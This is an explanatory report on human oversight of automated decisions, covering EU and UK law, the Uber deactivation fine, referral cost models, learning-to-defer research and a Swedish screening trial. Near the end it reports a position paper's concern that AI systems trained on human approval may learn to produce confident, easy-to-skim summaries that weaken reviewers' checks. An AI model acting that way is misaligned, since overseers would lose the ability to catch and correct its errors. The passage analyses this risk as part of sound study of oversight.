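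The judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind UK courts. But when someone judges whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful, UK law requires them to consider how far profiling produced the decision, which could lead to the same result.

### Exceptions and safeguards

The Court of Justice also confirmed in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a provider can be in breach even if the person affected has not objected.

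There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Such a decision may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

The benefit office has no contract with the claimant, and her consent would be doubtful because she can hardly refuse freely when the same office decides whether she can pay her rent. The office therefore needs legislation that authorises automated awards and lays down measures to protect claimants. Without it, the 180 automated awards a week would be unlawful even if every one were correct. Deciding them by hand would take 120 hours a week at 40 minutes each, on top of the 110 hours of casework that the four officers already have.

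A company that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. This intervention comes after the software has decided, and possibly only on request. It is easily confused with the human involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22, which must come before the outcome.

Other articles of the GDPR require the provider to disclose that it uses automated decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic behind them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the provider must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. Rijo notes that a company can't refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to put that claim to the competent authority or court.

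### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the proposal would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may leave a decision to software alone even if a person could have made it.

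That last point would matter most for the contract exception. A driver or loan applicant can currently argue that automation wasn't necessary because the company had staff who could make the decision. The Commission's wording would make that argument much weaker.

Member states seem to have resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a statement by a digital rights campaign group, welcomed a draft of the Council's first compromise text because it no longer contained the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the Council still had to negotiate the final wording with the Commission and the European Parliament, and the Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, coverage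 by the German news site Netzpolitik, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

Article 22 therefore still applied in its original wording in mid-November 2026. A provider that designs a service around the Commission's proposal takes the risk that those talks will produce a different text.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. The Act defines a solely automated decision much as European law does, and it includes the phrase "no meaningful human involvement" in the statute itself. By default, software may now make most significant decisions alone, as long as the provider has safeguards in place.

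Safeguards must include measures that:

- give the person information about the decisions taken about her;
- let her make representations about them;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest them.

Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data are still restricted. They require either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A decision that relies on public interest must also be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law. The Act also bars solely automated decisions based on "recognised legitimate interests", a short list of purposes, such as detecting crime, for which an organisation doesn't have to weigh its own interests against the person's.

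The difference is clearest in the benefit office:

| How the office handles the claim | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes an award from wage data | Needs a law that authorises it | Allowed with safeguards |
| Software makes an award and uses health data | Needs a law that authorises it and a substantial public interest | The same, plus the safeguards |
| Software recommends refusal, and an officer studies the file and decides | Not a solely automated decision | Not a solely automated decision |
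| Software recommends refusal, and an officer approves it unread | Probably solely automated, so it needs a law that authorises it | Probably solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| Software sends a refusal based on wage data | Needs a law that authorises it | Allowed with safeguards |

A UK office would still need a lawful basis for using the data and the legal power to decide claims. But it would largely be the office's own choice to let only officers refuse claims, as the invented office does. Articles 22A to 22D apply the same rules to automated refusals and automated awards, although a claimant who is refused can lose her home.

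The UK approach gives claimants with simple cases a quick answer, and those who dispute the outcome can still reach a person. But it shifts the burden from the provider to the claimant. Under Article 22, a provider has to find an exception before it automates a decision, while in the UK the claimant often has to notice the mistake and ask for help.

The Secretary of State may also make regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses of Parliament, declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. Such a regulation could accept a quick approval as meaningful, which would take a whole class of decisions outside the safeguards, or it could rule such approvals out. Ministers may add to the safeguards by regulation but may not amend the article that contains them.

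The same Act uses a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision that someone had two days to veto would therefore not be entirely automated, even if nobody ever used the veto. Under Article 22A, an officer who never opens the file would be unlikely to count as meaningfully involved.

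### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Unlike Article 22, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how developers design AI systems. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits and those that employers and platforms use to monitor workers or end their contracts. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer", so the benefit office would be a deployer.

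The developer has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

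Under a separate article, the deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each outcome. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. A benefit system at level 7 might satisfy Article 14 if a trained supervisor can reverse its decisions and stop it, but its refusals could still breach Article 22 if no law authorised them.

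Article 22 of the GDPR can also apply to software that the AI Act doesn't cover. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a fixed-rule benefit calculator would normally fall outside it but still be subject to Article 22. An office that checks only whether its software counts as AI could miss this stricter rule.

Article 14 doesn't apply to these systems yet. The duties for high-risk uses such as benefits and employment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in a second omnibus. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and Parliament voted on 16 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the change took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, including employment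 and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

### Laws that open more decisions to software

Outside Europe, some legislation expressly allows software to make decisions. In New Zealand, the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill was due for its first reading on 29 May 2026. The Green Party (2026), which opposes the bill, describes it as enabling automated decisions on "any and all" benefit matters.

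The Greens argue that a computer can't tell whether the rules fit a particular situation, or weigh what a refusal would do to a family. This is a strong objection to automating the income assessment of a cleaner on a zero-hours contract, but a much weaker one to automating an age check. If the bill is as broad as they claim, it lets the officials who run the system decide which kinds of decision to automate.

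Australia's social security law allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the head could make, and it treats the program's decision as the head's own. Legally, a person has decided, even if nobody has seen the claim. The European test would depend on who considered the case, so this provision alone would not make an automated refusal a human one.

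The Australian government has also been working on a general framework for automated decisions. It follows a 2023 royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework with a clear route to review, plain-language notice that a department uses automation, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation in November 2024. Like the UK's approach, the commission's recommendations would make automated decisions easier to see and challenge without requiring a person to make them.

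### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for decisions made without human involvement. The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and their customer ratings. It could flag a driver for suspected fraud for, say, taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. According to the regulator's statement, which *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes, the software then temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation.

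The regulator's reasoning covers the points every provider has to settle. Deactivation was a decision with a significant effect, because a driver without an account can't earn through the platform. It was solely automated, with what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, calls a "complete absence of human intervention". The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Kaamel notes that the announcement doesn't indicate whether Uber relied on an exception. A platform might argue that instant suspension is necessary for its contracts with drivers, but it would then owe them human intervention and a way to contest the decision.

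Uber disputes part of this. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that no such account was closed permanently without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The regulator maintains that software alone permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told a Dutch news site that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. This seems inconsistent with Uber's claim that it never did so, though the wording may be a journalist's paraphrase.

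Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the finding on temporary suspensions could stand. Calling the suspensions brief addresses how much harm they did, but doesn't show that a person imposed them. An hour's suspension may not be significant, but a week's would be for most people who live on their fares.

It also wouldn't be enough to show that a member of staff had some part in each permanent deactivation. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers within a week, on the ground that their dismissals were solely automated (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber hadn't contested that claim, so the order is weak evidence of what happened inside the company. A contested case from 2023 is more informative. The Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff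 played much more than a symbolic role in removing drivers for alleged fraud.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes temporary suspensions. The regulator has not published its own total. Still, at that rate 630 drivers would have lost their accounts over five years, and the fine would come to about €1.3 million per driver, so Uber's objection has some merit if permanent deactivations are the main harm.

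The regulator based the amount on the company's size. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was roughly €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be about €1.78 billion. PPC Land calculates that the fine is 46 per cent of that maximum.

Uber said it would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has. The outcome is hard to predict, partly because neither side has published the full decision. An analysis from May 2026 found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 had been annulled or was under challenge. The regulator accepts that Uber has stopped the conduct, so the appeal concerns past decisions and the size of the fine.

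Under the UK's current rules, similar software could be lawful if the platform had a suitable lawful basis, told drivers about the decision, and let them respond to it, contest it and have a person review it. The main question in a case like Uber's would then be whether those safeguards worked, whereas in the Dutch case it was whether a person had made the decision at all.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It has no exception for contracts or consent. Software may still flag a driver's suspicious detour, but a platform that wants to suspend drivers outside office hours will need someone on shift to decide.

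## Calculating which cases go to a person

Where the law lets software decide alone, the provider still has to choose which cases to refer, meaning to pass from the software to a reviewer. It could refer all of them or none, but it usually does better to refer only those in which a review is likely to prevent more harm than it costs. To find them, it needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the software's outcome is wrong in this case;
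- *L*, the loss from a wrong outcome, in euros, whoever bears it;
- *r*, the cost of one review, which is mostly staff time;
- *d*, the catch rate, which is the share of the software's wrong outcomes that reviewers correct;
- *f*, the chance that a reviewer spoils a right outcome by changing it.

If nobody reviews the case, the expected loss is *pL*. A 5 per cent chance of losing €2,000, for example, comes to €100.

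If somebody does review it, the provider pays *r*, and two things can still go wrong. The software may have made a mistake that the reviewer misses, which adds *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Or the software may have been right and the reviewer changes the outcome anyway, which adds (1 − *p*)*fL*. A review is worthwhile if these three amounts add up to less than *pL*. Solving for *p* gives the referral rule:

*p* > (*r*/*L* + *f*) / (*d* + *f*)

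The threshold falls as mistakes become more expensive and rises as reviews cost more or reviewers get worse. If a review costs more than *d* × *L*, no case is worth referring. For example, a €20 review of a €15 refund loses money even when the software is certain to be wrong.

### An example with 10,000 cases

A hypothetical service decides 10,000 cases. A wrong outcome costs €2,000 and a review costs €20. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of the software's mistakes and change 1 per cent of its right outcomes to wrong ones. A case is therefore worth reviewing if the software's probability of error exceeds a threshold of (20/2,000 + 0.01) / (0.6 + 0.01), or 3.3 per cent.

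| Chance that the software is wrong | Cases | Expected wrong outcomes | Net gain from reviewing one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | −€27.80 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 75 | €21 |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | €326 |

The service should refer the 2,000 riskier cases to a person and leave the other 8,000 to the software. The next table compares this with the alternatives and repeats the calculation for reviewers who catch only 20 per cent of mistakes.

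| Policy | Total cost, catch rate 60% | Total cost, catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | €610,000 | €610,000 |
| Review the riskiest 500 | €447,000 | €567,000 |
| Review the riskier 2,000 | €415,500 | €595,500 |
| Review everything | €637,900 | €881,900 |

Reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, even with the better reviewers, partly because of wages and partly because reviewers introduce errors. Among the 8,000 safest cases, they would correct 48 wrong outcomes but make 79 right ones wrong, a net increase of 31 errors.

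With a catch rate of 20 per cent, the threshold rises to 9.5 per cent, and the service should refer only the riskiest 500 cases. Under this rule, the service should send reviewers fewer cases when they miss most mistakes, although a manager may want to send more. Catch rates fall for several reasons, including automation bias. Raising the catch rate from 20 to 60 per cent here would save up to €151,500.

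Using a single *L* for every mistake is a simplification. Suppose that in a benefit office a wrongful refusal costs €6,000 and a wrongful award €2,000. If the software proposes a refusal, its mistake would cost €6,000, while a reviewer who overturned a correct refusal would cost €2,000. For a proposed award, the two losses are reversed. With these separate losses, the formula gives a threshold of 1.1 per cent for proposed refusals and 6.3 per cent for proposed awards. The calculation therefore supports sending officers more refusals than awards, but not the invented benefit office's practice of sending them every refusal.

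### The reject option

Software that can decline to answer has a "reject option". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In 1970, Chow studied the trade-off between how often a system errs and how often it declines. Under Chow's rule, the system should decline whenever the expected loss from its answer is at least as high as a fixed penalty for declining. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives this rule as a theorem.

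If reviewers never make mistakes, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the referral rule reduces to Chow's, with a threshold of *r*/*L*. In the example this is 1 per cent, and the 8,000 safest cases lie exactly on it. With perfect reviewers, the total would be €200,000 whether or not those cases were referred. But a service that used the 1 per cent threshold with its real reviewers would refer everything and pay €222,400 more than it needed to.

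*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. The case may be *ambiguous*, because the information on file fits more than one outcome or because the model is too simple for the pattern. For instance, software can't learn from old payslips, however many it has, which high wage came from covering for a sick colleague. The case may also be *novel*, meaning unlike anything in the training data. For example, software trained on local payslips might have to process a claim from someone who lives on a foreign pension.

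The referral rule can fail on novel cases because the software may be confident about them and wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the software. The benefit office could use such a filter to send the foreign pension case straight to an officer, and apply the threshold only to familiar kinds of claim.

### Learning to defer

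Chow's rule assigns the same fixed loss to every case passed to a person. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this with the loss from the person's own decision in each case, and called the method *learning to defer*. The system learns both to predict and to pass, and its training objective is based on the final decision, whether the system or the person makes it. The reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is always the same.

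Their example is software that detects skin cancer and is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would refer these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should answer despite its uncertainty. In the referral formula, this means letting *d* and *f* vary from case to case.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly artificial data, because real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. They simulated an accurate decision-maker, a strongly biased one, and one who was inconsistent about some groups. Deferring made the combined system more accurate, fairer, or both. These results are weak evidence about real staff, who may decide differently once they know that only difficult cases reach them.

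*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used real doctors' decisions about photographs of the back of the eye. Several doctors had independently graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5 per cent and the algorithm's was 4 per cent. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to about 3.5 per cent.

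The researchers estimated how much more often doctors would err than the algorithm on each photograph, and gave the algorithm those with the largest difference. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 per cent of the photographs, but many more than average on a small number, so an algorithm can beat doctors on average and still not be the best choice for every patient. Automating the easy photographs also let more doctors look at each of the rest. The researchers used stored grades to calculate the gain and did not try the division in a clinic.

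To use either method, a provider has to know how often its staff are wrong, and in which cases. A typical benefit office keeps only the final decision on each claim, so it would have to ask several officers to decide the same claims independently, and then establish the right answer.

More recent work deals with several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems in which the penalty for consulting an expert depends on both the expert and the case. In an experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), an algorithm learned from incoming images which of three experts to consult. Each expert's answers came from real people's labels, with noise added so that the expert was reliable in only four of the ten categories. The penalty for a consultation was a twentieth of the penalty for an error. The algorithm sent images to better-suited experts, but the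 researchers had built in the differences between them. Officers in a benefit office may differ much less clearly. They may also improve or tire, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from a working service comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, software decided which ones needed the second reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked:

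1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists saw the score and read the images. For scores of 8 and above, they then switched on marks that showed suspicious areas.
4. The software flagged the riskiest 1 per cent, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
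5. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination got the standard double reading.

A radiologist therefore read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman, which is at most level 4 on the ten-level scale. But software alone decided how many radiologists would read each one, which is level 7 or higher.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final result.

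| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

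The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. There were 12 per cent fewer with AI support, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. AI-supported screening therefore met the criterion, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. An expert panel also calls the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

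Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but judging by the rates, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers must be ones that a later screening round would have found, or that would have stayed unnoticed for longer, perhaps without ever doing harm. Hernström and colleagues argue that the additional cancers reflect earlier detection, since most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive type of early growth did not become more common. That seems plausible, but the trial's outcomes did not include deaths.

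MASAI's main weakness for a provider that wants to copy only the referral rule is that the trial tested several changes together. Radiologists did fewer second readings, but they also had risk scores and marks on the images. The trial can't separate these effects, so a service that only cuts second readings might save the time without finding the additional cancers.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the 655 women the software placed in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110. Hernström and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the final decision to radiologists.

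The women learned of the trial from their invitation letters and could decline to take part at the visit, as 172 did. The ethics authority waived written consent. Those who took part could not choose how many people read their images and did not know which group they were in.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The referral rule needs a *calibrated* score, meaning that the software is wrong in about 5 per cent of cases with a score of 5 per cent. Many scores are not calibrated. The MASAI software's developers set its scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score. A 10 therefore means only that an examination is among the riskiest. Even if all 338 cancers in the AI group had scored 10, they would have made up only about one in eleven of the 3,800 examinations with that score.

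Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for different classes of outcome to limit the damage from wrong probability estimates.

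Underestimating risk and overestimating it can have very different costs. If the software in the example gives the 1,500 medium-risk cases a score of 2 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent, the service will leave them unreviewed and lose €31,500. If it instead gives the 8,000 safest cases a score of 4 per cent, the service will review them all and lose €222,400. The overestimate costs about seven times as much, mainly because there are so many safe cases.

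Default thresholds have a similar problem. The typical confidence threshold for ServiceNow's support chatbot is 60 per cent. Even if the confidence score were the true chance that an answer is right, this threshold would suit the reviewers in the example only if a mistake cost about €85.

Calibration can also change with a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening data, compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Both gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. A hospital that kept its threshold at 10 after the update would therefore send different women to a second reader. For its threshold to stay meaningful, a provider has to keep checking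 error rates after launch, including in cases that no reviewer normally sees.

### Too few reviewers

The referral rule assumes that the service can buy as many reviews as it needs at €20 each. If its staff can do only 1,000, it should start with the cases that gain most from review, which are all 500 of the riskiest and 500 of the medium-risk ones. This brings the total to €436,500.

This is €21,000 more than under the best policy, because reviewing each of the 1,000 medium-risk cases left out would have saved €21. A manager can compare this figure with the cost of overtime. The service would benefit from paying up to €41 for each additional review, and at that price the threshold is exactly 5 per cent.

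Raghu and colleagues include such a limit in their method by giving the planner a fixed amount of human effort to allocate. They also let the effort vary between cases, so an office might spend ten minutes on most referred claims and an hour on the hardest.

However, an annual budget does not prevent queues. If 300 claims arrive on the first Monday of the month, a referred claimant may wait for weeks, and this delay is a further drawback of reviewing her claim. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts with this kind of backlog. A simple approach is to raise the threshold for referral as the queue grows, but then a claimant's chance of reaching an officer depends on the day she applies. The office could avoid that by paying provisional awards while people wait.

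### Losses that fall on somebody else

The provider pays for reviews, but the person served bears most of the loss from a wrong outcome. Suppose that each mistake in the example costs the provider €100 in complaints and corrections, and the person served the other €1,900. A provider that counts only its own loss will set *L* at €100. Its threshold is then 34 per cent, and it will review nothing, since even the riskiest cases have a 30 per cent chance of error.

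Leaving the 2,000 riskier cases unreviewed is correct from the provider's point of view, because reviewing them would raise its own costs from €30,500 to €58,775. But reviewing them would save the people served €222,775. The formula can't correct for this, because it accepts whatever losses the provider enters. A regulator or court can bring the provider's losses closer to those of the people served by making it pay compensation for wrong outcomes.

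Even an honest estimate of *L* is hard to make, because one claimant may find a missing €300 a nuisance while another may lose her home over it. An average doesn't reflect this difference. If the office knows that a claimant is already behind on rent, it can use a higher *L* for her, which lowers the threshold and makes her claim more likely to go to an officer.

### Error rates that differ between groups

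A score that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong for some people. Suppose that 400 of the 8,000 safest cases come from people who are paid weekly, and that the software gets 10 per cent of these wrong. It then makes 40 mistakes in these cases and 40 in the other 7,600. The overall error rate is still 1 per cent, so a check of the whole group finds no problem. But people with weekly pay account for half of the mistakes and only 5 per cent of the cases, and no reviewer sees any of their cases. If the service scored people with weekly pay separately, it would refer all 400 cases to a reviewer and save €32,800.

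Referral helps a group only if reviewers treat that group well. Madras and colleagues argue that software should defer less often on a group that the decision-maker is biased against. If reviewers caught only 10 per cent of the mistakes about weekly pay, the threshold for those cases would be 18 per cent, and the rule would leave them with the software. That keeps the total cost down but leaves the 40 mistakes uncorrected. The service would do better to train its reviewers or fix the way the software handles weekly pay.

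Madras and colleagues also add a penalty to the training objective when false positive or false negative rates differ between groups. This can reduce overall accuracy, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

A provider can't do any of this without knowing who belongs to which group. The MASAI trial did not record ethnicity because Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, do not routinely collect it. Up to 35 per cent of the women the trial targeted had an immigrant background, but its results can't show whether a single reading served them as well as it served everyone else.

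### Rights that have no price

Under the referral rule, a review is useful only if it corrects a wrong outcome, so reviewing a correctly refused claim wastes €20. But the claimant may still have a legal right to put her case to a person, whether or not she would win. The Platform Work Directive's ban on automated account suspensions likewise applies even to software that is nearly always right.

It is safer to remove such cases before applying the rule than to enter a very large *L* for them. A very large *L* sends them all to a reviewer, but it also makes every other comparison in the calculation meaningless, and somebody may later lower the figure to save money. Once these cases are removed, the provider can use the formula for the rest, including to decide which of them deserve a second reviewer.

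The service can still calculate the cost of guaranteeing a human decision. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 safest cases are proposed refusals, and the service promises that a person will decide each of these refusals. With the original figures, the promise costs €27,800. If a wrongful refusal costs €6,000 and a wrongful award €2,000, the promise costs €3,800, or less than €4 per claimant.

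## Making human review effective

In the example with 10,000 cases, raising the catch rate (the share of the software's mistakes that reviewers correct) from 20 to 60 per cent saved up to €151,500. The referral rule treats that rate as fixed. A provider that wants to raise it has to find out why its reviewers miss mistakes.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Suppose the benefit office's software attaches a stranger's wages to a claim and recommends refusal. An officer checks the recommendation and approves it. She could have done so for at least six reasons:

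- Automation bias: a payslip in the file contradicts the wage record, but she trusts the software over the payslip.
- Anchoring: she saw the word "refuse" before she opened the file, and her own view never moved far from it.
- Fading vigilance: the last hundred recommendations were right, and she has stopped expecting a wrong one.
- Lost skill: she hasn't worked out an income by hand for two years, and an odd figure no longer looks odd to her.
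- Lack of time: she has forty seconds per file.
- Lack of authority: she notices the mistake, but every override needs her supervisor's signature and counts against her in her appraisal.

Human review can fail for reasons that need very different remedies, even though the claimant gets the same letter in each case. A course on automation bias won't help an officer who has only forty seconds to review a case, and an extra half-hour won't help one whose manager punishes overrides.

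More accurate software makes it harder for reviewers to stay vigilant. Each of the office's four officers reviews about 30 claims a week. If the software is wrong about 5 per cent of them, an officer gets three wrong recommendations a fortnight. At 1 per cent, she gets one about every three weeks and has to stay alert through about a hundred correct recommendations to catch it.

### The irony of automation

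In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare cases it can't handle. But doing routine work is how people keep their skills and know what the system is doing. As the system becomes able to do more, its operator becomes less ready to step in when it fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other studies. These found, for example, that people accept a system's wrong suggestions, and that they agree with its decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. Developers who supervise coding agents say they grow distant from the code they review. An early study of brain activity found weaker connectivity in people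 who wrote essays with a language model.

Mitchell and colleagues infer that checking AI for long enough weakens a person's ability to check it. This goes further than their evidence, which is mostly about people using AI for their own work, such as writing an essay with a chatbot. The inference is plausible, particularly for officers who once decided claims themselves and now only approve them, but the paper doesn't present a study that followed reviewers for months and found that they caught fewer errors over time.

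They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident, easy-to-skim summaries, which would make the next review worse. This is a second inference, and they present it as a risk. It couldn't happen with a fixed-rule benefit calculator, because the calculator isn't trained on approvals.

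One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to authorise each action. That makes the task harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

### When people and AI do worse together

A provider that adds a human reviewer to an AI system hopes that the two together will do better than either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to find out how often this happens. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

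The results below are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, corrected for small samples. A positive value means people and AI together did better than the benchmark.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
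| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but adding a person often didn't improve on the AI's results alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The benefit office handles refusals the same way.

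Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an earlier set of experiments, which used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

The AI got 27 out of 100 hotel reviews wrong and 27 out of 100 birds wrong. Participants working with the AI got 31 hotel reviews wrong, so they must have changed at least four of its right answers to wrong ones. With birds, participants working with the AI got only ten wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes, or 63 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This is a hypothesis, but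 it fits the results well.

If human review helps most where staff decide better than the software, a provider should find out how well its staff decide without the software before it relies on them to correct it. An officer probably judges a cleaner's irregular income better than software does, but she is worse at adding up twelve identical payslips, so her review is much more useful for the irregular income.

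The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against review than the headline figure suggests. The experiments varied widely, and researchers chose tasks that suited a laboratory. The benchmark also assumes that a provider knows whether its staff or its software is better, which it may not know in advance. Most importantly for a service, an accuracy score counts every mistake equally. Suppose officers correct five wrongful refusals, worth €6,000 each, but introduce ten wrongful awards, worth €2,000 each. Their review adds five mistakes overall but reduces the total loss by €10,000.

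The AI in these experiments is also old now. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Still, finding the same pattern with newer systems makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to outdated AI.

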